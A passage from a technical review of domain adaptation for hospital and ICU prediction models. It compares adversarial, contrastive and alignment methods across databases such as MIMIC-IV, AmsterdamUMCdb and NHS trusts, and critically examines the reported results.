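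A model's score at its own hospital is a poor baseline for judging how well it transfers. The Amsterdam network ranked patients by risk of death better in Boston (0.774) than in Amsterdam (0.721), so Boston's patients were evidently easier to rank.

Small differences in the table mean little. The standard deviations between training runs were at most 0.006 for the AUROCs, but they do not include the variation due to which patients ended up in the test set. Amsterdam's test set had 2,964 patients, of whom about 255 died. If each patient counted once, an AUROC of 0.72 would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.036. Comparisons between methods on the same patients are more precise, but probably not precise enough to distinguish 0.772 from 0.768.

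A method can raise AUROC while lowering the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which depends mainly on how many of the patients with the highest predicted risks go on to have the outcome. For decompensation from Amsterdam to Boston, VRADA raised AUROC by 0.019 but lowered AUPRC from 0.198 to 0.184. CDAN had the highest AUPRC of the methods in the table, 0.217, just ahead of CLUDA's 0.215.

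Some of the difference between the two databases may be a data error. Prothrombin time, a blood-clotting test measured in seconds, had a mean of 15.1 and a standard deviation of 6.3 in Boston, compared with 3.5 and 43.5 in Amsterdam. The Amsterdam figures are not plausible for patients and suggest extreme or miscoded values. A domain classifier could use such an error to recognise the hospital, and checking the units would remove it more reliably than adversarial training.

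### How much the domain classifier contributes to CLUDA

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same patient's record and different representations to different patients' records. It needs no outcome labels, so it can use records from both hospitals.

CLUDA makes the altered copies by hiding part of the early history, blanking out a random stretch of time, dropping whole measurements and adding a little noise. It does this separately for each hospital. To link the hospitals, it also matches each target patient to the source patient with the closest representation and pulls the two representations together. It uses gradient reversal alongside both steps.

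Ozyurt and colleagues removed these parts in turn. The next table compares the domain classifier alone (nearly the same design as CoDATS), the two contrastive steps alone, and all the parts together.

| Task and direction | No adaptation | Domain classifier only | Contrastive steps only | Both (CLUDA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decompensation, Boston to Amsterdam | 0.771 | 0.772 | 0.787 | 0.791 |
| Decompensation, Amsterdam to Boston | 0.745 | 0.761 | 0.771 | 0.774 |
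| Mortality, Boston to Amsterdam | 0.709 | 0.709 | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| Mortality, Amsterdam to Boston | 0.774 | 0.778 | 0.784 | 0.789 |
| Length of stay, Boston to Amsterdam (kappa) | 0.169 | 0.160 | 0.196 | 0.202 |
| Length of stay, Amsterdam to Boston (kappa) | 0.122 | 0.120 | 0.125 | 0.129 |

Over the four transfers scored by AUROC, the mean was 0.750 without adaptation, 0.755 with the domain classifier alone, 0.772 with the contrastive steps alone, and 0.773 with CLUDA. Almost all of CLUDA's gain therefore came from the contrastive steps. Adding the domain classifier to them raised the score by 0.003 to 0.006 in five of the six transfers and lowered it by 0.008 in the other, mortality from Boston to Amsterdam.

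Alignment can still be useful, because pulling each target patient towards a similar source patient also aligns the hospitals. For predicting length of stay with a model adapted from Boston to Amsterdam, this matching seems to have been the essential step. The domain classifier reached a kappa of 0.194 when combined only with neighbour matching, but 0.155, worse than no adaptation, when combined only with the altered copies.

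Contrastive learning can also make transfer worse. Ozyurt and colleagues replaced their version with neighbourhood contrastive learning, which gives similar representations to nearby time windows from one patient's stay. The mortality prediction score for transfer from Boston to Amsterdam dropped to 0.677, below the 0.709 without adaptation. They suggest that a patient's outcome label can change between neighbouring windows, so the method gives similar representations to records that the outcome predictor has to separate.

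The domain classifier's small effect probably isn't due to a coding mistake, because in the same study the classifier on its own raised accuracy from 65.5% to 83.3% on HAR, one of the motion-sensor datasets used to test CoDATS. However, it lowered accuracy on another, WISDM, from 63.9% to 58.6%.

For mortality prediction across age groups, the domain classifier alone raised the average AUROC slightly within Boston (0.750 to 0.754) but lowered it within Amsterdam (0.696 to 0.686), from Boston to Amsterdam (0.707 to 0.696) and from Amsterdam to Boston (0.690 to 0.682). CLUDA raised all four averages by 0.023 to 0.033.

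### The cost at the source hospital

Ozyurt and colleagues also tested each adapted network on held-out patients from its source hospital, which shows whether hiding which hospital a patient came from lowers accuracy there. The last column gives results for CLUDA without its domain classifier.

| Source hospital and task (AUROC) | No adaptation | VRADA | CoDATS | CDAN | CLUDA | CLUDA without domain classifier |
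|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, decompensation | 0.831 | 0.817 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.832 | 0.841 |
| Boston, mortality | 0.831 | 0.827 | 0.832 | 0.776 | 0.836 | 0.842 |
| Amsterdam, decompensation | 0.813 | 0.798 | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.825 | 0.832 |
| Amsterdam, mortality | 0.721 | 0.729 | 0.724 | 0.712 | 0.750 | 0.749 |

The largest reported loss is CDAN's in Boston, where its AUROC for mortality was 0.776, against 0.831 without adaptation, but the 0.776 may be an error. If correct, the loss is larger than any gain CDAN made at a target hospital. Yet CDAN's AUPRC for mortality there was 0.513, exactly the same as without adaptation. AUROC can fall while AUPRC stays the same if the ranking gets worse only among low-risk patients, but a drop this large would be unusual. The companion table of AUPRC results also has an obvious error, since another method's entry for Boston, 0.830, repeats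 its AUROC.

Without that entry, the losses are modest. VRADA lost about 0.015 on decompensation at each hospital, and CoDATS lost 0.006 in Boston and gained slightly elsewhere. The cleanest comparison is within CLUDA, because only the domain classifier changes. Adding the classifier lowered AUROC at the source by 0.006 to 0.009 in three of the four cases and made almost no difference in the fourth.

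The adapted model's drop in performance at the source hospital matters to a vendor that wants one model for both hospitals. It doesn't affect the source hospital's patients if that hospital keeps its original network and gives the adapted one to the target. The drop also shows that the domain classifier makes the encoder discard some information about illness along with information about the hospital.

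The contrastive steps also improved results at the source hospital. CLUDA raised kappa for length of stay from 0.178 to 0.216 in Boston and from 0.246 to 0.276 in Amsterdam. Much of its advantage on this task therefore comes from a generally better encoder rather than better transfer.

### Heart failure in Boston and Los Angeles

Zhang, Chen and Bui (2022), in *AdaDiag*, found a clearer benefit from adversarial training. They predicted whether a patient would receive a first diagnosis of heart failure at the next hospital visit. The input was a time-ordered sequence of codes for the patient's abnormal laboratory tests from earlier visits, without the measured values. They used 27,782 patients from MIMIC-IV and 18,736 who had been in intensive care at the UCLA hospitals in Los Angeles.

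The two hospitals differed far more than the Boston and Amsterdam data did. Heart failure later developed in 27.7% of the Boston patients and 16.4% of the Los Angeles patients. Patients averaged 5.3 visits in Boston and 15.1 in Los Angeles. Even after the researchers translated both sets of local codes into a standard vocabulary, Boston had 272 different codes and Los Angeles 1,218, with only 139 in common.

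The encoder is a Transformer, a network that relates every item in a sequence to every other. Zhang and colleagues pre-trained it on sequences from both hospitals, without outcome labels, by hiding 15% of the codes and training it to predict them. They then trained it on the source hospital's outcome labels. The adversarial version adds a critic that estimates the Wasserstein distance between the hospitals, as in the method of Shen and colleagues, with a weight of 0.2. Training alternates between the critic and the encoder, which pushes the encoder in the same direction as a gradient reversal layer would.

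The table shows AUROC at the target hospital. The oracle is the pre-trained network without a critic, trained on the target hospital's labels.

| Model | Boston to Los Angeles | Los Angeles to Boston |
|---|---|---|
| One-directional recurrent network | 0.463 | 0.512 |
| Two-directional recurrent network | 0.662 | 0.654 |
| Transformer | 0.622 | 0.631 |
| Transformer with critic | 0.646 | 0.658 |
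| Pre-trained Transformer | 0.682 | 0.673 |
| Pre-trained Transformer with critic (AdaDiag) | 0.709 | 0.696 |
| Oracle | 0.817 | 0.800 |

Adding the critic raised target AUROC by 0.023 to 0.027 in all four comparisons where it was the only change. The 95% margins of error for the target scores were about ±0.01, and the gains for the pre-trained network were statistically significant in both transfer directions. Source AUROC fell slightly, by 0.0015 in Boston and 0.0054 in Los Angeles. The paper does not report the spread over repeated training runs, which is a real gap for adversarial training.

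Even so, the critic recovered only about a fifth of the difference between the unadapted pre-trained network and the oracle. Pre-training on both hospitals' records helped more, by 0.059 in one direction and 0.042 in the other. As with CLUDA, learning what patients' data look like from the target's unlabelled records produced a larger gain than hiding which hospital the data came from.

The critic in the Boston to Los Angeles model was also very simple. Zhang and colleagues tried several designs and chose one with no hidden layers, which can detect only differences between the two hospitals' average representations. Matching those averages was enough to gain 0.027. Directly penalizing the difference between them might have done the same without an adversary, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

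That model's outcome predictor was linear too, so matching the averages would also tend to make predicted risks too high for Los Angeles, where heart failure was less common. The paper reports no calibration results.

Another missing baseline is a model limited to the 139 codes that appear in both the Boston and Los Angeles data. The other 1,079 Los Angeles codes never appear in Boston, so Boston's labels give no direct information about what they mean. Comparing against this baseline would show whether the critic did more than teach the network to handle unfamiliar codes.

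### Sepsis in the PhysioNet 2019 hospitals

*A Self-Supervised Learning Framework for Domain Invariant Early Prediction of Sepsis* (Perla, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compares several adaptation methods on the two hospital systems in the PhysioNet 2019 data. The task was to predict sepsis six hours before its onset from up to 40 hourly variables. Hospital A supplied 20,336 patients for training, and hospital B supplied 16,000 for testing. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing network) used another 4,000 patients from hospital B, with their sepsis labels. The study therefore does not test adaptation without labels from hospital B, although it compares methods built for that purpose.

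Perla and colleagues list DANN among the methods in their abstract, but they report results for CDAN. The other three methods, Deep CORAL, SASA and DSAN, have no domain classifier. SASA matches the pattern of dependence between measurements, and DSAN matches the hospitals separately within each predicted outcome. They attached all four methods to a gated Transformer network (GTN), which has one branch for relationships over time and one for relationships between variables. Their own model, GTN-SimMTM, has no alignment term. It pre-trains the GTN on hospital A by hiding parts of each series and reconstructing them, then fine-tunes it on the 4,000 labelled patients.

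Besides AUROC, they report the contest's utility score, which rewards alarms from 12 hours before to 3 hours after sepsis onset and penalises missed cases and false alarms. A perfect model scores 1 and a model that never raises an alarm scores 0.

| Model | Utility score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GTN, hospital A only | −0.02 | 0.58 |
| GTN, 4,000 patients from hospital B only | −0.02 | 0.59 |
| GTN, hospital A, then fine-tuned on hospital B | 0.06 | 0.64 |
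| GTN with Deep CORAL | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| GTN with SASA | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| GTN with CDAN | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| GTN with DSAN | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| GTN-SimMTM | 0.26 | 0.72 |

CDAN scored 0.02 higher in AUROC and 0.09 higher in utility than ordinary fine-tuning. With its original encoder instead of the GTN, it did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.68 and a utility of 0.18, but the model without any alignment did best.

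These numbers are weak evidence. GTN-SimMTM has the highest AUROC in the table, which is hard to reconcile with its AUPRC of 0.01, against 0.05 for CDAN on the same patients. Perla and colleagues also cite an AUROC of 0.81 for the best contest entry, well above all of their own models, but a utility score of −0.5. At their stated learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸, no weight in the network could move by more than about 0.0004 during training, so either the figure is a misprint or the networks barely learned.

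### Other recent designs

Some newer methods keep information about the hospital instead of hiding it. ExtraCare, the model in *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare*, splits each patient's representation into two orthogonal parts. One part predicts the outcome, and a penalty on the difference between average representations keeps it similar across domains. The other part is facility-specific. A domain classifier trains on it with an ordinary gradient, so that it captures information that identifies the facility. The paper reports better accuracy than most methods that align representations. It assumes pure covariate shift, which excludes changes in the measurement process like those between Boston and Dresden.

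Two other studies use adversarial training for shifts that do not involve a second hospital. *Bridging Data Gaps of Rare Conditions in ICU* (2025) adapts models from common diseases to rare ones. Removing its adversarial step cut AUPRC for predicting 30-day readmission in MIMIC-III from 0.716 to 0.481, though the score without the step varied widely (standard deviation 0.139), as one would expect with rare diseases. For predicting death in intensive care in eICU, AUPRC was about the same with the step (0.709) as without it (0.713).

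*Predicting Partially Observed Long-Term Outcomes with Adversarial Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation* addresses the case where only some outcome labels are available. When a hospital predicts death within a year, it already knows that some recent patients have died, but it can't yet label the rest as survivors. The method aligns the representations of earlier and recent patients overall, and uses the known deaths to align the representations of dying patients across the two groups.

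Few published studies test label-free transfer between intensive care databases. *SLICES* (2026), a benchmark for networks pre-trained on intensive care records, tests transfer between MIMIC-IV and eICU, but always fine-tunes on labels from the target database.

### Tuning and the choice of rivals

A study can overstate how well label-free adaptation works if it uses target labels to choose its settings. Ozyurt and colleagues avoided this. They chose the network's size and learning rate by the training objective on held-out patients, which needs only source labels. They chose the weight on each adaptation term that gave the best predictions on held-out source patients.

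That rule uses no target labels, but it favours weak adaptation, because a stronger domain classifier tends to reduce accuracy at the source. Of the weights they tried for the domain classifier (0.1, 0.5 and 1), 0.1 would often be the safest choice. They justify the rule by the theorem of Ben-David and colleagues, whose bound includes source error, but the weight also changes the bound's other two terms. Plain adversarial methods might have done better with a weight chosen on target labels, though a hospital without labels could not have chosen it that way.

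Zhang and colleagues also chose their heart failure models using held-out source patients. Perla and colleagues describe only training, fine-tuning and test patients, with no validation set, and the number of training rounds varies from model to model. They may therefore have picked those numbers by looking at test scores.

The other common weakness is that researchers run competing methods themselves. Ozyurt and colleagues did this generously, searching settings separately for every method and crediting each competing method with the better of its results with and without altered copies of the data. Yet in their tests, the method of Cai and colleagues, which its designers had tested on age groups in MIMIC-III, "repeatedly was not better than random", and they left it out. VRADA, which performed best in its designers' own tests on age groups, did slightly worse than no adaptation when Ozyurt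 and colleagues tested it on Boston age groups.

Other researchers who used DANN as a baseline also found little benefit. In *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025), it barely improved on ordinary training in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, although the domains in that study were mostly groups of patients within one hospital.

AdaDiag has the opposite problem, because its adversarial part was the researchers' own contribution and none of its baselines used adaptation. This may partly explain why the critic gained about 0.025 in AdaDiag, while the domain classifier alone gained 0.005 on average between Boston and Amsterdam. The tests of CLUDA with and without its domain classifier are less open to either suspicion. The classifier was part of the researchers' own design, so they had no reason to make it look weak, but they found that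 it added very little.

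## Training with outcome labels from every hospital

When every hospital supplies outcome labels, a network can train on all the records together, and an invariance term is worthwhile only if it improves on this pooled training. The worst danger of gradient reversal is that the encoder may match one hospital's dying patients with another's survivors. Labels from both hospitals remove this danger because such a match raises the outcome loss.

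Having outcome labels from every hospital also weakens the case for removing hospital information from the representation. A pooled network that can tell the hospitals apart can learn a separate rule for each where the rules differ, as they did for oxygen settings in Boston and Dresden. An invariance term adds a constraint, so with unlimited data it could not lower the minimum outcome loss that training can reach, and it might raise it. The term can therefore help only when data are limited, for example by stopping the network from memorising local patterns that will not recur in new patients.

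### A shared part and a local part

Khoshnevisan and Chi (2020), in *An Adversarial Domain Separation Framework for Septic Shock Early Prediction*, combined records from two American health systems, Christiana Care and the Mayo Clinic. They used the records to predict septic shock, a stage of sepsis in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. Staff recorded vital signs every 244 minutes on average in one system and every 44 minutes in the other, or about 12 and 65 readings of each vital sign over 48 hours.

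Khoshnevisan and Chi argue that alignment suits differences between patient populations but not differences in how hospitals collect data, which they call systematic bias. Their network therefore has one encoder shared by both hospitals and a local encoder for each. All three are variational recurrent networks, as in VRADA. The network aligns only the shared representation, so the local ones can capture each hospital's recording habits.

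An orthogonality penalty discourages the shared and local representations from storing the same information. The usual form multiplies each shared feature by each local feature, adds the products over the patients in a batch, and squares the totals. Suppose four patients have shared values of 1, −1, 1 and −1. If their local values are 2, −2, 2 and −2, the products add up to 8 and the penalty is 64. If they are 2, 2, −2 and −2, the products cancel and the penalty is zero.

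The penalty can miss nonlinear overlap. If the shared values are −1, 0 and 1 and the local values are 1, 0 and 1, the products also sum to zero, although each local value is the square of the shared one. The penalty can therefore be zero even when the network hasn't separated local habits from general illness.

A Wasserstein critic like that of Shen and colleagues measures how far apart the hospitals are in the shared representation. Training alternates between updating the critic and updating the rest of the network to jointly reduce that distance, the outcome loss, the reconstruction loss and the orthogonality penalty.

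The local encoders can help by supplying hospital-specific information to the prediction. They can also encode details needed for reconstruction, so the shared encoder does not have to keep them.

### What separation added to pooled training

In the 48-hour version of the task, pooled training reached an AUROC of 0.749. Two versions that forced both hospitals into one representation scored 0.742 and 0.749, so hiding which hospital a patient came from did not help by itself. VRADA did slightly better, at 0.757. The full model, with its local representations, reached 0.793.

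The standard deviation of that last score was 0.047, slightly more than the gain of 0.044 over pooled training. Differences between models on the same patients usually vary less than the scores, so the gain may still be real. But the comparisons add the adversary first and the local encoders second, so they don't show what local encoders would achieve without the adversary. A simpler network with a few extra layers for each hospital might have gained as much.

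Khoshnevisan and Chi sampled equal numbers of patients with and without septic shock from each hospital, which removed label shift. This favours alignment because the conflict that Zhao and colleagues proved for unequal outcome rates cannot arise. Forced unification still did not beat pooled training. In ordinary use, septic shock is much rarer and its rate differs between hospitals, so the conflict would return.

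The test set also mixed patients from both hospitals. AUROC compares each patient who had septic shock with each patient who did not, so if the hospitals contribute equally, half of the pairs contain one patient from each hospital. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.80 within each hospital but gives everyone at hospital B a higher risk than anyone at hospital A. It then ranks only half of these mixed pairs correctly, and its overall AUROC is 0.65. Putting the two hospitals' risks on the same scale would raise it to about 0.80 without improving the ranking within either hospital. Part of the gain from separation could come from aligning the scales in this way, which a correction for each hospital would achieve more simply.

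*Unifying Domain Adaptation and Domain Generalization for Robust Prediction* (Khoshnevisan and Chi, 2021) extends the design to three medical systems and reports better predictions of septic shock in all three. When tested on a system left out of training, the model performed better than or close to models trained on that system's own labels. Both results combine the effects of using more data and separating the representations, so they provide little evidence about the effect of the invariance term alone.

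### Equal error rates in four English hospital groups

*An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning* (Yang, Soltan and colleagues, 2023) also uses an adversary to make a model's errors similar across hospitals. The model predicts COVID-19 in patients arriving at emergency departments, using data from four NHS trusts (the organisations that run public hospitals in England) in Oxford, Portsmouth, Birmingham and Bedfordshire. The input is one set of routine blood tests and vital signs per patient, not a time series, but the study measures how much performance the model loses when the hospital is hidden and every hospital supplies labels.

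Their goal was equalized odds, which requires the same sensitivity (the share of infected patients the model flags) and the same false positive rate (the share of uninfected patients it flags) at every hospital. They calculated the standard deviation of each rate across the four trusts, which would be zero if the rate were the same at all four.

Unlike the domain classifier in DANN, their adversary receives only the predicted risk and the patient's true COVID-19 status, and is trained to predict the trust from them. Because the true status is an input, the predictor does not have to remove differences in COVID-19 prevalence from its predictions. Infected patients made up about 2% of the Oxford records and 12% of the Bedfordshire records. A perfect predictor would give the adversary no extra information about the trust, whereas in a DANN it would still reveal some when outcome rates differ.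 The network's hidden layers may still contain plenty of information about the trust.

If L_P is the predictor's loss, L_A the adversary's loss and α the weight on the adversary, the predictor trains to reduce

L = L_P + L_P/L_A − αL_A

Yang and colleagues added the middle term, L_P/L_A, expecting it to push the predictor in the right direction early in training and then fade away. But an adversary that ignores its input and predicts the overall proportions of the four trusts for every patient already has a loss of about 0.74, because nearly three quarters of the patients came from Oxford. A trained adversary should do at least as well, so L_P/L_A stays larger than L_P and more than doubles the weight on predicting COVID-19 throughout training. With α = 1 and a predictor loss of 0.1, the adversary's effective weight relative to the outcome is about half of α.

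The training set had 150,304 patients from all four trusts, and the test set had 37,577 others. The plain network had an AUROC of 0.905 and the adversarial one 0.902, a difference far smaller than the margin of error of about 0.012 on each score. Adversarial training reduced the spread in sensitivity between trusts from 0.0200 to 0.0173 and the spread in false positive rates from 0.0529 to 0.0480.

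The change in sensitivity is too small to distinguish from chance. The Bedfordshire test group had only about 29 infected patients and the Birmingham group about 88. If the true sensitivity were 88% at every trust, chance would typically produce a spread of about 0.03, more than either model showed. The differences in false positive rates are too large to be due to chance, but the adversary reduced them by only about a tenth.

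### The cost in false alarms

*Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning* (Yang, Soltan and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the same group, found a larger loss in performance. It left out the 114,957 Oxford patients seen before the pandemic, all uninfected, and tested on 14,585 patients. The comparison included XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and versions of the network and XGBoost that gave more weight to patients from the smaller trusts. It also included a reinforcement learning model that received larger rewards for correct predictions at under-represented trusts.

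| Model | AUROC | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Spread in sensitivity | Spread in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.891 | 0.879 | 0.324 | 0.022 | 0.065 |
| Network with trust weights | 0.894 | 0.883 | 0.314 | 0.033 | 0.055 |
| Adversarial network | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.358 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.879 | 0.887 | 0.378 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| XGBoost | 0.900 | 0.875 | 0.280 | 0.024 | 0.057 |
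| XGBoost with trust weights | 0.901 | 0.892 | 0.319 | 0.014 | 0.057 |

The adversarial network's AUROC was 0.009 below the plain network's and 0.018 below XGBoost's. Its false positive rates varied less across the trusts but were higher on average. It flagged 358 of every 1,000 uninfected patients, compared with 324 for the plain network and 280 for XGBoost. Much of the reduction in variation may therefore have come from worse performance at the better trusts. Reinforcement learning had the least variation across trusts in both error rates, but it also produced the most false alarms.

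A hospital group that has labels from each site can also set a separate risk threshold at each one. That would bring sensitivity close to the target everywhere without retraining the model or changing how it ranks patients within any site. False positive rates could still differ between sites, because a threshold cannot correct for the model ranking patients less well at some of them. In their first study, Yang and colleagues suggest site-specific thresholds for later work, but the results above use a single threshold for all four trusts.

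### Adding a hospital in Vietnam

The four trusts belong to one national health service, so their records differ less than those of hospitals in different countries. *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries* (Yang, Clifton and colleagues, 2024) added intensive care patients from the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City. This hospital specialises in infectious disease, and 74.7% of its patients had COVID-19, compared with 4.3% to 12.2% at the English trusts. It supplied 1,092 of the 42,385 training patients and 364 of the 33,095 test patients.

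The researchers could use only the 19 measurements available in both countries, so they dropped C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, among others. Respiratory rate and temperature differed the most between the countries. The researchers suggest that busy staff in Vietnam may not have counted breaths carefully unless a patient looked unwell, and note that the hospital there used non-digital thermometers. Respiratory rate was also the most important input to the XGBoost model, so removing it might make the hospitals' data more alike but would also remove much of the signal.

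They compared the adversarial network with networks trained without one or both of these measurements. The table gives AUROC for all five sites together and for the Vietnamese hospital alone.

| Model | All sites | Vietnamese hospital | Spread in sensitivity | Spread in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.876 | 0.836 | 0.086 | 0.264 |
| Plain network | 0.866 | 0.723 | 0.075 | 0.246 |
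| Network without temperature | 0.863 | 0.768 | 0.070 | 0.226 |
| Network without respiratory rate | 0.839 | 0.694 | 0.052 | 0.196 |
| Network without either | 0.837 | 0.677 | 0.053 | 0.186 |
| Adversarial network | 0.852 | 0.757 | 0.074 | 0.227 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.858 | 0.781 | 0.056 | 0.204 |

Adversarial training raised AUROC at the Vietnamese hospital by 0.034, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Across all sites, it lowered AUROC by 0.014, which was significant. The decrease came from the English trusts, where AUROC ranged from 0.853 to 0.901 with the plain network and from 0.830 to 0.849 with the adversarial one.

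Leaving out temperature did at least as well at the Vietnamese hospital, with an AUROC of 0.768, and lowered the overall AUROC by only 0.003. This worked because the network could get most of the information in temperature from other inputs. The result supports checking individual measurements before trying to align whole representations. Leaving out respiratory rate made the error rates more equal but lowered the AUROC both at the Vietnamese hospital and overall.

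XGBoost was the best model at the Vietnamese hospital by a wide margin, although it was trained without any hospital-invariance objective. Most of the plain network's difficulty there therefore came from the network, not from a lack of information in the data. A fair test of adversarial training would also have to count the gap between the plain network and XGBoost, and adversarial training closed less than a third of it.

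False positive rates at the Vietnamese hospital were very high for every model. The plain network flagged 83% of uninfected patients there and the adversarial network 77%. The test group had about 92 uninfected and 272 infected patients, so the adversarial network raised about five fewer false alarms. It also missed about nine more infections, so some of the drop in false alarms is equivalent to a small shift in the threshold. The single threshold, set to give a sensitivity of about 0.9 over all the sites, is poorly suited to a hospital where three quarters of the patients are infected.

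### From a large sepsis database to small hospital cohorts

Some hospitals may have far fewer labels than others. In *Domain-invariant Clinical Representation Learning by Bridging Data Distribution Shift across EMR Datasets*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the 40,336 patients of PhysioNet 2019 to help train time-series models for much smaller groups. The smallest target in their COVID-19 experiments was Tongji Hospital in China, with 361 patients, 166 of whom died. HM Hospitals, a Spanish group, supplied 4,255 patients, 540 of whom died.

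The source and target records shared few variables. Tongji had 75 variables and HM Hospitals 99, of which 18 and 26 also appeared in PhysioNet. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave each variable its own small recurrent network, so that they could transfer the networks one at a time. Their method has three stages:

1. They train a teacher network to predict sepsis in PhysioNet.
2. They train a second network on the same task. Gradient reversal makes its representations of the shared variables similar in the two datasets, and another loss keeps its summary of each source patient close to the teacher's.
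3. They copy the recurrent networks into a model for the target hospital and continue training on its labels. A variable that PhysioNet lacks starts from the network for the PhysioNet variable whose time course looks most similar, whatever the two variables measure.

The adversarial step only provides a starting point. The model then trains on the target hospital's outcomes without a constraint that keeps the representations invariant, so it can recover any local information that gradient reversal removed.

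The models predicted death and length of stay. The table compares AUROCs for death, averaged over five splits of the target data.

| Model | Tongji Hospital | HM Hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, no transfer | 0.982 | 0.890 |
| DANN | 0.981 | 0.882 |
| CoDATS | 0.725 | 0.674 |
| Full method | 0.983 | 0.871 |

The full method did no better than training on local data at Tongji. At HM Hospitals it did worse by 0.019, a large difference compared with the standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.009. For length of stay, it reduced the average error by about 0.11 days at Tongji and 0.04 days at HM Hospitals. The mean squared error at Tongji fell from 36.4 to 35.4, a change smaller than its standard deviation of about 4 across splits.

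CoDATS scored far below every other transfer method, but this is weak evidence about gradient reversal because some of the baselines evidently failed to learn the task. An ordinary recurrent network in the same comparison scored 0.509 for death at Tongji, no better than guessing, on data where other models exceeded 0.98. The full method's lead over those baselines is therefore not informative.

Zhang and colleagues also swapped the training and test portions, which left about a fifth of the patients for training, a setting where outside data should help most. The full method reached an AUROC of 0.976 at Tongji, against 0.951 for DANN, but DANN was slightly ahead at HM Hospitals, 0.859 to 0.852. These results don't include the same network without transfer, so they don't show whether transfer helped. Zhang and colleagues also did not test removing the adversarial loss while keeping the teacher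 and the copied networks.

### How many sepsis labels alignment needs

Tranchellini and colleagues made the most systematic comparison using labels from both source and target hospitals. They varied the amount of target data for sepsis prediction and tested transfer in both directions between HiRID and each of two American databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU, with three types of network. They left out transfer between MIMIC-IV and eICU because they could not rule out that some patients appear in both.

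They compared six ways of building a model for the target hospital:

- using a source network unchanged;
- fine-tuning, which here means updating only the last layers of the source network;
- retraining, which starts from the source network and updates all of its weights;
- local training on target data alone;
- pooled training on both datasets, which they call fusion;
- supervised domain adaptation, which trains on both sets of labels and adds a penalty for differences between the representations.

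The penalty was either the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) or CORAL, neither of which is adversarial. Tranchellini and colleagues note that they did not test adversarial adaptation. Their results therefore bear on whether alignment helps when labels are available, but do not establish whether a domain classifier would work as well.

The best method depended on the number of labelled stays from the target:

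| Labelled target stays | Best methods |
|---|---|
| Up to 8,000 | Retraining, then pooled training |
| 8,000 to 32,000 | Alignment with MMD or CORAL |
| Over 32,000 | Pooled training by AUROC and local training by the precision-recall measure; for convolutional networks alone, retraining |

In the middle range, alignment beat retraining and fine-tuning by 3 to 8% in AUROC, and its results varied the least. Fine-tuning, the method earlier sepsis studies used most, did poorly throughout. In the digit experiment of Johansson and colleagues, by contrast, refitting only the output network on a frozen encoder was nearly enough. Sepsis models may need changes in how the encoder processes the measurements, since hospitals measure different things at different rates.

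The middle range requires many labels. Sepsis developed in about 5 to 6% of stays, so 8,000 stays contain roughly 370 to 510 cases, depending on the database, and 32,000 contain about 1,500 or more. Someone has to determine when sepsis began in each case before alignment can use it. Ganin and colleagues did not design gradient reversal for hospitals with that much labelled data.

The ranges also confound size with location. HiRID has only 24,055 training stays, too few for the largest range, and the largest three of its six training subsets all fall in the middle range. An advantage for alignment in the middle range could therefore partly reflect HiRID itself, which differs more from the American databases than they differ from each other. Tranchellini and colleagues also used only one random seed, so their comparisons do not measure how much each method's results vary between training runs.

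The penalty's weight needed tuning, as λ does in gradient reversal. Tranchellini and colleagues chose an MMD weight of 1 for two of the network types and 10 for the third, and CORAL weights of 1,000 or 10,000. These weights gave the best overall performance, but the paper does not state which patients were used to judge it. If they included test patients, the results for alignment are somewhat too high.

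Pooled training and alignment are also hard to compare because they weighted target patients differently. During alignment, the researchers repeated the smaller dataset until it matched the larger one in size, while pooled training combined the two without repetition. With eICU as the source and half of HiRID's training data as the target, HiRID patients make up about 11% of the pooled data but half of the data used for alignment. Giving the target hospital more weight would probably help a model meant for that hospital, even with no penalty on the representations. The comparison lacks a run with the same repetition and a penalty weight of zero, which would separate the effect of the weighting from that of the penalty.

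## Tests on hospitals left out of training

To test domain generalization, in which a model is built without data from the new hospital, researchers train on all but one of several hospitals with known outcomes and test on the one left out. They repeat this for each hospital, so four hospitals give four models and four tests. This leave-one-out design is the strictest test that existing records allow, because data from the held-out hospital is not used to train the model or choose its settings.

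### Why invariance may stop at the training hospitals

In this design, the domain classifier has one output for each training hospital and none for the new one, so the encoder learns to hide only the differences among the training hospitals.

Suppose three training hospitals differ in how often staff measure lactate, but all record respiratory rate for nearly every patient. Gradient reversal pushes the encoder to ignore the frequency of lactate tests. If the new hospital often lacks respiratory rate, as Dresden did, the encoder has not been trained to handle its absence. A newly trained classifier could recognise the new hospital from its patients' representations, and the outcome predictor would receive representations unlike those it was trained on.

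Invariance carries over to a new hospital if its records are distributed like a mixture of the training hospitals' records. If hospitals A and B have the same distribution of representations, a hospital whose patients are 30% like A's and 70% like B's has that distribution too. But in that case, training on the pooled records without gradient reversal also covers every kind of patient at the new hospital, so gradient reversal may improve performance there very little.

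Even this test is easier than real use. Before they start, researchers convert all the databases to shared variables and units, and they can see the held-out records while doing so. A real new hospital may not measure some of those variables, or may record them in a way nobody has checked.

### Four databases and three outcomes

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Generalisability of deep learning-based early warning in the intensive care unit*, applied the design to 334,812 stays from AmsterdamUMCdb, HiRID, eICU and MIMIC-IV. After exclusions, 311,400 stays remained. The input was an hourly grid of 48 measurements plus age, sex, height and weight, with flags for missing values. The networks predicted three outcomes:

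- death in intensive care, predicted once, after the first 24 hours;
- acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, predicted every hour for the next six hours;
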